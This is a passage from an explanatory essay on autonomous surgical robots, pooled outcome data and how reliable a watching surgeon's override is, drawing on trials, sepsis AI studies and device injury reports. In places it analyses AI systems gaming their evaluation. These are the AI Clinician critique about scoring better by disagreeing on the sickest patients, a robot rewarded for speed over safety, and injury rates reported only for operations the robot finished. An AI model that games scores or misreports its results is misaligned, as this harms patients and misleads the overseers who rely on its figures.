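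In *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002), Fisher's team analysed 1,851 of the women. After 20 years, about 47% of those who had a mastectomy were still alive, compared with 46% in each lumpectomy group. The risk of death after lumpectomy with radiation was 0.97 times the risk after mastectomy (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.14). The trial therefore could not exclude a small difference in either direction, but it was strong evidence against the belief that women needed the larger operation to survive.

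The choice of outcome to measure also mattered in the same trial. Cancer returned in the treated breast in 39.2% of women who had lumpectomy alone and 14.3% of those who also had radiation. A robot trained only to maximise survival would have rated the two treatments almost equally, despite this large difference in recurrence.

B-06 supports trusting a randomised trial over expert conviction, but it gives much weaker support for trusting routine records. *The History of Early Breast Cancer Treatment* describes large population studies in which women who kept the breast lived longer than those who had a mastectomy, an advantage that B-06 did not find. One possible reason for the difference is that healthier women more often had the smaller operation. A system that learned only from such records might have reached roughly the right recommendation while overestimating its benefit.

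Doctors were so reluctant to enter patients that the trial risked closing early without an answer. *Physicians' Reasons for Not Entering Eligible Patients in a Randomized Clinical Trial* (Taylor, Margolese and Soskolne, 1984) reports a survey of the trial's 94 principal investigators, nearly all of whom replied. Of those who had held back eligible patients, 73% worried about the effect on their relationship with the patient, 38% found informed consent difficult and 22% disliked discussing uncertainty. Robots that choose a technique at random would only partly avoid the last problem, because someone would still have to tell patients that nobody knows which technique is better.

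A fleet of robots also could not have produced the results much sooner. B-06 started in 1976, and its first results appeared in 1985, according to *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer*. Robots could recruit patients faster, but cancers would take just as long to return. Data from the past year can reveal bile duct injuries, which usually become apparent within weeks, but they show very little about whether a cancer operation worked.

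The trial's size did protect it against some bad data. An investigator in Montreal had falsified records, and an audit found six B-06 charts with false dates. When researchers reanalysed the trial, the results barely changed, because only six charts among two thousand were false. A pool of robot records would likewise protect against a few faulty machines, but not against a fault that every robot shares.

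Finally, B-06 concerned a choice that surgeons and patients make before the operation, when they have time to read and debate the evidence. If a fleet ran a comparable trial of its new way to expose the bile duct, a surgeon could study the results in advance. The objection that the technique is unfamiliar would then carry little weight against those results.

### The surgeon in the room

A patient benefits from the robot if it does better than the surgeon who would otherwise operate, even if the best surgeons do better than the robot. How much surgeons' results vary therefore matters as much as their average.

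Blohm and colleagues divided the Swedish operations into four groups by how many gallbladders the surgeon had removed in the previous year. In planned surgery, the odds of a bile duct injury were 1.41 times as high for surgeons who had removed nine or fewer as for those who had removed more than 33, and 1.58 times as high for those who had removed 10 to 19. Assuming the busiest surgeons injure a duct in 0.25% of operations, the 10-to-19 group would do so in about 0.39%. That gap is almost as large as the improvement in the worked example. A robot that matched the busiest surgeons, without discovering anything new, could bring some patients a similar benefit.

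These figures are averages for groups of surgeons, and volume is only a rough guide to skill. The surgeons who operated least did slightly better than the group above them, and in urgent surgery Blohm and colleagues found no significant difference in bile duct injuries by surgeon volume. Some of the variation also comes from differences between hospitals. In planned surgery, hospitals in the two lower volume groups had odds of injury 1.75 and 1.97 times those of the busiest hospitals. A robot installed in a small hospital would work with that hospital's staff and facilities, so it might not achieve the results it gets elsewhere.

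The hospital would also know much more about the robot than about the surgeon. If a fleet injured 300 bile ducts in 100,000 operations, its true rate would probably lie between 0.27% and 0.33%. If a surgeon had done 720 operations without an injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.42%, which is worse than the Swedish average. The surgeon might well be better than the robot, but nobody could show that from the surgeon's injury record.

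If robots take over most of the operating, as Hodson predicts, surgeons who mainly watch would operate as rarely as the lowest-volume surgeons in Sweden, or even less often. Their claim to perform the operation better than the robot would weaken each year, even if the robot never improved.

### What happens when people override algorithms

A surgeon with a worse average record than the robot could still improve results by stepping in only when the robot is wrong. Researchers have examined whether people can do this, but most closely outside the operating theatre.

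Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in an American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommends release or detention to the judge, who can override it. The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants released by more lenient judges. They could do this because cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

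The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done no worse by overriding it at random. The other 10% of judges, who did better than the algorithm, overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

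The more and less successful judges had similar years of experience, so a hospital should not assume that its most senior surgeon is the best at overriding a robot. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence. A surgeon who recently dealt with a severe haemorrhage might similarly become too quick to stop the robot, though the study of judges cannot establish that.

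In other ways, the comparison with judges is unfair to surgeons. A judge has to predict what a defendant will do weeks or months later, but a surgeon watching the robot can see tissue tearing as it happens, which GR00T-H cannot. Extra information of this kind helped the successful judges. A judge's override also settles whether the defendant goes free, while a surgeon who stops a robot in a safe state can look again and let it continue.

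Doctors have shown a similar pattern when they depart from written guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures (Abaluck and colleagues, 2021). But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. This may mean that doctors know something the guidelines leave out.

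*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, but where the person was better alone, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone.

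In one of the experiments, people sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and the same kind of AI scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a surgeon who performs worse than the robot may also be poor at spotting its mistakes.

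The AI's explanations and statements of confidence made no significant difference on average. This makes it less likely that a robot could settle a dispute well by reporting how good its data are.

More recent evidence from medicine is mixed. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that, in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The same article says that people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A *JAMA* article summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes AI less accurate. However, *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) found that physicians' input improved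 AI diagnoses of complex cases. Physicians may have the most to add in complex cases, which may also be where surgeons are most likely to disagree with a robot.

This research applies only partly to surgery. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A robot observed by a surgeon proceeds unless the surgeon intervenes, so the surgeon's poor judgement would worsen fewer of its choices. The experiments also mostly scored average performance, in which a trivial mistake can count as much as a disastrous one. In surgery, a single correct stop might prevent an irreversible injury.

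An instrument keeps moving while a surgeon thinks, unlike a diagnosis on a screen, so a surgeon with two seconds to decide will probably judge less well than the physicians in these studies. That strengthens the case for relying on pooled data, but the shortage of time also makes it riskier to let the robot overrule the surgeon, because it may make the cut before the surgeon can get better evidence.

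The research is most relevant when a surgeon objects to the robot's technique in general, because a randomised trial of 31,200 operations is better evidence about that than any surgeon's career. It is least relevant when the surgeon sees bleeding that the robot has not detected. The surgeon could accept every figure from the trial and still be right to stop the robot, because the trial measured the technique's usual results and the surgeon can see that this operation is going differently.

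## How can pooled data be wrong about the patient on the table?

Records of routine operations, which Hodson's robot seems to cite, can be confounded because surgeons may save one technique for difficult cases. This can make the better technique look worse.

### A better technique with a worse record

In this hypothetical example, surgeons use each of two techniques 10,000 times. They choose technique A mostly for easy cases and technique B mostly for hard ones.

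| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90 complications in 9,000 (1.0%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Hard cases | 100 in 1,000 (10%) | 540 in 9,000 (6%) |
| All cases | 190 in 10,000 (1.9%) | 548 in 10,000 (5.5%) |

B has the lower complication rate in both groups, but A looks almost three times as safe overall because 90% of its patients were easy cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A robot trained on the totals would use A on everyone, so a patient with a hard case would face a 10% risk of complications instead of 6%.

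The usual remedy is to compare the techniques within each group, then average the results over the same mix of patients. Half of these 20,000 patients were easy cases, so A's adjusted rate is (1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.5%, and B's is (0.8% + 6%) / 2 = 3.4%. But engineers can do this only if the records show which cases were hard. A surgeon may choose B after seeing that the tissue is inflamed, while the record contains only the patient's age and diagnosis. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical calculation can confirm that the data include every such influence. Random assignment is the best answer to confounding because, on average, it balances even unrecorded influences.

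A real pattern in the data can also be a dangerous guide to treatment. In a 2015 paper on intelligible models for healthcare, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

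The researchers caught the error because that model consisted of rules they could read. They could not inspect a more accurate neural network this way, and decided it was too risky to use on patients. Readable rules would help less with a surgical robot's unorthodox move, because a real improvement on accepted practice might look as wrong to doctors as the mistaken asthma rule did.

### The AI Clinician

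The closest real system to Hodson's robot gave advice about drugs. Sepsis is an abnormal immune response to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree on how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski and his colleagues described a system they had trained on the records of intensive care patients to make these decisions.

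The researchers summarised each patient's condition every four hours and assigned it to one of 750 states. They divided treatments into 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. They estimated from the records how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each action. The system received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. A computer calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected score. On average, the resulting policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given.

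This is outcome-based learning from pooled data, but the researchers could not ethically let an untested policy treat patients to see whether it worked. They estimated its results from patients whom doctors had already treated, using a method called importance sampling. In its basic form, each patient's result receives this weight:

*w* = ∏ₜ π_AI(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_doctors(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

For each decision *t*, the formula divides the probability that the AI would have chosen the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would have chosen it. It multiplies these ratios to get the patient's weight. If the AI always recommends the same treatment in a given state, a single disagreement with the patient's doctors reduces that weight to zero. The evaluation then depends only on patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done.

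A dataset may contain very few patients whose treatment matched a policy's advice at every decision. Gottesman and colleagues studied 19,275 sepsis patients, with an average of 13 decisions each. Assuming doctors matched the policy half the time, independently at each decision, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or about two in the whole dataset. Variants of this matching method use more of the data but introduce biases of their own. Unorthodox policies are the hardest to evaluate this way because doctors have rarely followed them.

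Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski's team built for the original evaluation, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to the scoring method. A no-drug policy matches only patients whom doctors left untreated, and most of those patients were not very ill. They argued that the AI could raise its score in a similar way by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, because those patients' deaths would then barely count against it.

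Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, accepted this explanation of the no-drug score but denied that it applied to the AI. They replied that if the AI had merely learned to favour untreated patients, it would have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. That is a good answer to the charge that the AI had learned to withhold treatment in general, but it does not settle whether the score was fair, because a policy can prescribe plenty of drugs and still disagree with doctors mostly about the patients who died.

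To defend their model of how patients' conditions change, Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the treatments that doctors usually chose. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality. This close match supports the model's predictions about usual care, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under the AI's different policy.

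Jeter and colleagues' other main evidence is less convincing. They trained their own version of the system on 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while this version advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient proves little. They also noted that the patient's real doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

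Gottesman and colleagues found similar problems six months before the AI Clinician was published. Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician, so they were not opposed to the idea. In their experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm learned that aggressive treatment led to bad results. It had almost no records of very sick patients who went untreated, and nothing to show that they would have done worse than those who were treated.

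The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the training on the same data, changing only the random starting point for grouping patients into states. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. A learned policy also looked better than the doctors' under one evaluation method but not under another. If two robots trained on the same operations would recommend different moves, the amount of pooled data is a poor reason to trust either robot.

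Pooled data can be especially misleading about rarely used treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports that common treatments for very ill patients have consistently poor results, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimated values.

Suppose a standard move causes complications in 3% of patients, and ten unusual moves each cause them in 6%. If surgeons have tried each unusual move on 20 patients, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will have no recorded complications. A robot that picked the move with the best recorded results would almost certainly pick one that doubles the risk.

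Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the AI to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. The limit makes the advice safer, but a surgical robot with the same limit could hardly discover a move that surgeons don't already make.

Some of the AI Clinician's advice may still have been right. Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published after their original paper, in which giving a vasopressor earlier than usual brought more patients' shock under control. This supports one part of the AI's strategy, although controlling shock does not guarantee survival. The support also comes from a trial of the treatment, not from the records that trained the AI. Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and asked for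 tests on new patients. Komorowski also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which advises researchers on how to use past records more safely.

AI treatment advice is still hard to evaluate. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how AI advice affects critical care physicians' decisions. It judges treatments by their estimated value for past patients and by experts' ratings. Expert ratings avoid some of the problems of importance sampling, but they are a poor test of unorthodox advice because experts may rate a treatment lower simply for differing from their own practice.

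### When the average does not fit the patient

A randomised trial removes confounding, but its main result is still an average. In the earlier bile duct example, a new technique halved the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. That average would also result if the technique lowered the rate to 0.1% in nine-tenths of patients but doubled it to 0.6% in the remaining tenth, perhaps because their anatomy is different.

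The trial of 31,200 operations would include about 3,120 of the patients whom the new technique harms. About nine injuries would be expected in the half who had the new technique, and about five in the half who had the customary one. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Researchers would need about 7,800 of these patients in each group to detect the doubled injury rate reliably. The trial would therefore support the new technique, which is the right choice for most patients but the wrong one for a tenth of them.

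Even a perfect result for a subgroup would not show how a technique affected one patient, because nobody can observe that patient having the operation both ways. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) makes this point about sepsis, where treatments strongly affect results on average but their effect on individual outcomes is "largely unknowable". In surgery, cause and effect are sometimes easier to judge. If an instrument cuts an artery and blood fills the view, the surgeon can tell what caused the bleeding without a trial.

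A robot can be far more likely to injure patients with rare anatomy without its overall injury rate changing noticeably. Suppose that one patient in 500 has a bile duct in an unusual position, and that the robot injures the duct in 10% of these patients and 0.3% of everyone else. The risk for patients with the unusual duct would be more than thirty times the usual one, but 100,000 operations would include only 200 of them, and the robot would injure 20. Its overall injury rate would be 0.32% instead of 0.30%, so a hospital that checked only the total would see little cause for concern.

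A patient's anatomy can differ from the anatomy in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. The robot's policy still produces an action for any image it receives, including one unlike anything it was trained on. Engineers can program the robot to pause when an image looks unfamiliar, but the image may look ordinary when fat hides a misplaced duct.

Equipment changes too. While Nelson and colleagues were testing their suturing policies, the instruments wore down and the team had to replace some cameras with slightly different ones. ACT, the smaller model trained only on suturing, did worse than in its originally published tests. GR00T-H still completed a quarter of its sutures, and the team suggests that its varied training made it more resilient. However, with an unfamiliar wound and different lighting, GR00T-H was far better than the model without surgical training at driving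 and extracting the needle (42.5% against 5%), but only slightly better at tying knots (50% against 45%).

A hospital can test a robot on its own equipment and patients before relying on it. This local validation should show whether the robot works with the hospital's cameras and instruments, but it is much less useful for detecting rare injuries. If a hospital saw no bile duct injuries in 300 test operations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, more than three times the usual rate. Few of those 300 patients, and quite possibly none, would have the unusual duct.

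### What the records leave out

Open-H-Embodiment contains few failures, and Nelson and colleagues want future recordings to include labels for failures, tissue contact and instrument state. Engineers can teach a robot to recover from a missed grasp by staging problems, as in SRT-H's training. But they can stage only the problems they think of, and they can't injure patients to obtain examples.

Takeovers can remove failures from a robot's record in another way. In a hypothetical example, a robot starts 10,000 operations and surgeons take over 300 that are going badly. Thirty of those 300 patients are injured, as are ten of the 9,700 whose operations the robot finishes. The injury rate is 0.1% if the manufacturer counts only the operations the robot finished, but 0.4% if it counts all the operations the robot started. A robot's claim to have the best results worldwide could be based on either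 figure.

Researchers can avoid the lower figure by counting every patient in the group where they began, as the B-06 breast cancer trial did with women who needed a mastectomy after a lumpectomy. But the 0.4% then describes the robot and its observing surgeons together. A surgeon's takeover might have caused some of those injuries and made others less severe, so the figure is a poor guide to how the robot would do if it could refuse to hand over.

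Even complete records are misleading if engineers train the robot to pursue the wrong result. In the opinion piece *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) observes that AI systems track operating time and the robot's every movement but not complications after surgery or long-term results. He warns that efficiency measures may encourage speed over safety.

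Adding a penalty for injuries helps only if the penalty is large enough. If a robot gains one point for each minute it saves and loses 100 for each injury, a move that saves one minute but injures one extra patient in 200 would still raise its score by half a point on average. Training would therefore favour that move.

Komorowski and colleagues faced a related choice when they developed the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues criticised them for rewarding the system only for survival, which gave it no direct signal about dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve short-term measurements, including blood pressure and oxygen levels, can reduce survival later. Both points are reasonable. Survival at 90 days is hard to trace to any one decision, but short-term measurements may be a poor guide to whether the patient benefits. A surgical team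 could measure both and check whether they correlate.

### One mistake in every hospital

A surgeon's bad habit mostly harms that surgeon's own patients. If the habit doubles a 0.3% injury rate, a surgeon doing 200 operations a year will cause about one extra injury every 20 months. If a software update has the same effect on a fleet doing 2,000 operations a day, it will cause six extra injuries a day. If injuries take two weeks to appear, the update will have caused 84 before anyone notices the first. These figures are assumed, but the difference in scale comes from giving every robot the same policy.

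Consulting another robot with the same policy would not help, because it would probably make the same mistake. Agreement among a thousand such robots is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand surgeons who reached their conclusions separately. Surgeons share teachers and textbooks, so their opinions are not fully independent either, but they do not all change technique at once.

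Releasing an update in stages limits the injuries it can cause, but a small trial may not quickly show that the update is at fault. Suppose the manufacturer first updates 5% of the fleet and compares the results with those of the other robots. If the updated robots perform 100 operations a day, the update would cause 0.3 extra injuries a day instead of six. After two weeks, the manufacturer would expect about eight injuries among the updated robots, compared with about four in the same number of operations under the old software, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

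Using the earlier sample-size formula, adjusted for the much larger comparison group, the manufacturer would need about 5,300 operations by updated robots to detect the doubling reliably. Collecting them would take 53 days, and the last injuries would appear two weeks later. By then, the update would have caused about 20 extra injuries. If the manufacturer had updated every robot at once and compared the results with older records, it would have had enough operations within three days, but the update would have caused about 100 extra injuries by the time the last injuries from those operations appeared.

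Staged release therefore prevents many injuries in this example, but it takes more than two months. A manufacturer that updates its software every month would never finish testing one version before replacing it. Staged release also works poorly for harms that take years to appear, such as the return of a cancer. If the first hospitals to receive an update are large teaching hospitals, their results may not apply to other hospitals.

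### Injury reports after a software update

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but it is not a robot. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would now use machine learning. Reuters investigated what followed, and Tuoi Tre News published the article as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

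Before the change, TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

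Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth was still urging the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to resolve a dispute about evidence.

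Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to roughly 25 a year (100 in about four years), but the cause has not been established. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after the change, the rate per operation would be about the same. Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA also warns that its reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. But hospitals may fail to report some malfunctions, so the true number could be higher.

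The wider figures have the same limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some problems emerge only once hospitals start using a device, though a recall does not necessarily mean that the AI was at fault or that anyone was hurt.

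Manufacturers can sell most AI devices without testing them on patients, because they can instead cite an earlier authorised device, even one without AI. If TruDi's new software had gone to some hospitals first while others kept the old version, and all had recorded their operations and injuries, investigators could now compare the two injury rates.

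## How reliable is a watching surgeon's alarm?

Pooled data can mislead a robot about the patient on the table, so a hospital may want a surgeon to watch as a check. Like a medical test, the surgeon's alarm can miss a dangerous move or sound when the move is harmless. The check's usefulness depends on how often the surgeon makes each kind of error.

### Injuries the surgeon did not notice

Much of what researchers know about how surgeons miss danger comes from studying surgeons who were operating rather than watching. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) examined 252 major injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals. They compared surgeons' notes of the original operations with X-rays, the findings of repair operations and, in 22 cases, unedited video. They attributed 97% of the injuries mainly to misperception and 3% to poor technique.

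In the most common type, 61% of the total, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the smaller duct that the surgeon is supposed to cut. Tissue held the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct, so the common duct seemed to lead straight into the gallbladder, as the surgeon expected the cystic duct to. The surgeon then cleared the tissue around the common duct and cut it on purpose.

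Surgeons who injure a bile duct usually feel no alarm. In 75% of the 252 operations that Way and colleagues analysed, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 (6% of the 252) early enough to limit the damage. In 88 operations the surgeon noticed an extra duct or leaking bile, but in 33 of these the surgeon misread the anatomy, usually by reporting an additional duct of the kind some patients have. Way and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement already made. Stewart and Way later studied this bias in 280 injuries in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*.

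Surgeons' expectations made a large difference to whether they recognized an injury. During some of the operations, surgeons injected dye into the ducts and took an X-ray. Of 60 routine X-rays, 43 showed the injury, but surgeons interpreted only nine of the 43 (21%) correctly. When surgeons took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases (94%). Injuries that arouse suspicion may also be easier to see on an X-ray, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. A surgeon who has watched a robot perform hundreds of operations without trouble is more like the surgeon reading a routine X-ray.

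The study does not show how often surgeons miss danger, because it includes only patients who were injured. If surgeons had been about to injure a duct 1,000 times and had stopped themselves 748 times, they would have caused the 252 injuries in the study, and their alarm would have worked about three times in four. If they had been about to injure a duct only 300 times and had caused the same 252 injuries, it would have worked about one time in six. Both totals are hypothetical, and the study is compatible with either.

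The 97% figure also depends on a broad definition of misperception. Way and colleagues counted cases in which a surgeon damaged an unseen duct while working at what seemed a safe distance from it as misperception, though other reviewers might call them poor judgement. They also knew the outcome when they looked for clues on the videos. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* names misread anatomy as the main cause of these injuries but cites the same 252 cases, so it adds little independent support.

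An illusion like this could mislead an observing surgeon in two ways. If the robot mistakes the common duct for the cystic duct, the surgeon, who sees the same image, may not notice the error. If the robot correctly avoids the common duct and works towards the hidden cystic duct, the surgeon may think it is heading for the wrong structure and stop it. The surgeon would be equally confident in both cases, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an alarm is justified.

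### What the surgeon may know that the robot does not

An alarm is most valuable when it comes from information that the robot lacks. Touch gives an observing surgeon less of this advantage than one might expect. A surgeon's fingers can find the edge of a gallbladder under a layer of tissue, and Way and colleagues believe that losing this sense is the main reason the most common type of injury occurs more often in keyhole surgery than in open surgery. But an observing surgeon who is not holding an instrument feels nothing. The robot may sense more, because engineers can build force sensors into surgical tools, as *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) points out.

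The surgeon may know things about the patient that a robot working only from camera images cannot, such as that an earlier operation left scars around the liver or that a scan showed an artery in an unusual place. The anaesthetist may also warn the surgeon that the patient's blood pressure is falling, which can be the first sign of bleeding outside the camera's view. Engineers could give the robot the patient's notes and the readings from the anaesthetic monitors, but they would have to decide in advance which facts mattered, while a surgeon can respond to a warning that nobody planned for.

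A surgeon can also notice a faulty camera, for instance if the picture freezes while the instruments are still moving. To notice this, the surgeon needs another way to see what is happening, such as watching the robot's arms. A slight delay or distortion in the picture could cause both the surgeon and the robot to misjudge what is happening.

A surgeon who stops the robot because the anaesthetist has reported a sudden fall in blood pressure is adding evidence the robot lacks. If the surgeon stops it because a move looks strange on the screen, the robot has the same evidence, and the surgeon may be interpreting it worse.

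### What watching does to judgement

Surgeons who watch a reliable machine for hours may stop looking closely. They may also develop automation bias, accepting the machine's output too readily. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was marking possible growths. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help from AI. Both experiments involved finding abnormalities in images, whereas a surgeon watching a robot operate also has to judge movements as they happen.

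Fear of blame may make automation bias worse. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that doctors may feel under pressure to agree with AI. In comments republished in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), he imagines an expert who overrules an AI, makes a mistake and then has to defend the decision. Agreeing might seem less risky, and a surgeon watching an autonomous robot can agree by doing nothing. Other surgeons may distrust the robot too much and raise more false alarms.

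A surgeon who decides to take over must first work out which vessels the robot has closed, what each instrument is holding and what would happen if it let go. Much of the research on how people regain control from automation comes from driving and aviation. Its figures may not apply to surgery, because a driver who takes the wheel usually faces an ordinary road, while a surgeon who takes over after a series of unorthodox moves may face an operating field that no surgeon would have created.

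In 33 of the operations in the bile duct study, the surgeon switched from keyhole to open surgery because the anatomy was hard to see. Even with a direct view and the use of touch, the surgeon discovered the injury in only six of the 33. These surgeons had been operating from the start, so they already knew what had happened. An observing surgeon might need longer, and delay can harm the patient. For example, if we assume that a patient is losing 300 millilitres of blood a minute and the surgeon takes 20 seconds to find the source, the patient loses another 100 millilitres in that time.

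### When people decide to step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how experience affects the decision to intervene. Each of the 27 participants watched a simulated robot, a tracked vehicle, explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving it a new destination. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour. In three of the tunnels the robot eventually got stuck. In the fourth it kept moving but chose a long route it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one.

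The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts. Novices often reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experts gave it time to free itself. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored after each intervention. The robot explored significantly more with help from either of the more experienced groups than it did alone, but not with help from novices.

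Participants' confidence did not match their performance. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2. Yet the intermediate group's interventions helped more than the novices'.

The tunnel in which the robot never got stuck is the most relevant to surgery. There, only a few participants noticed that the robot had chosen the wrong route, and the robot did better alone than with human help. A surgical robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong duct likewise gives the surgeon no obvious cue, unlike one that freezes or drops a needle.

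These results are a weak basis for predictions about surgeons. The study had only five experts, and eight participants gave no confidence ratings. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four attempts as if they came from different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The experts' patience was sensible because a vehicle stuck in a tunnel loses only time, but a surgical robot could destroy an artery while the surgeon waits ten seconds to see whether it corrects itself. Participants also differed mainly in their experience with robots and AI, so a surgeon who has removed thousands of gallbladders might still be a novice at supervising a robot.

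### Will surgeons lose the ability to object?

Hodson predicts that surgeons who rarely operate will be poorly equipped to dispute a robot's plan. The closest test so far comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. Spotting an adenoma is a little like spotting a robot's error, because both depend on noticing something in a moving image.

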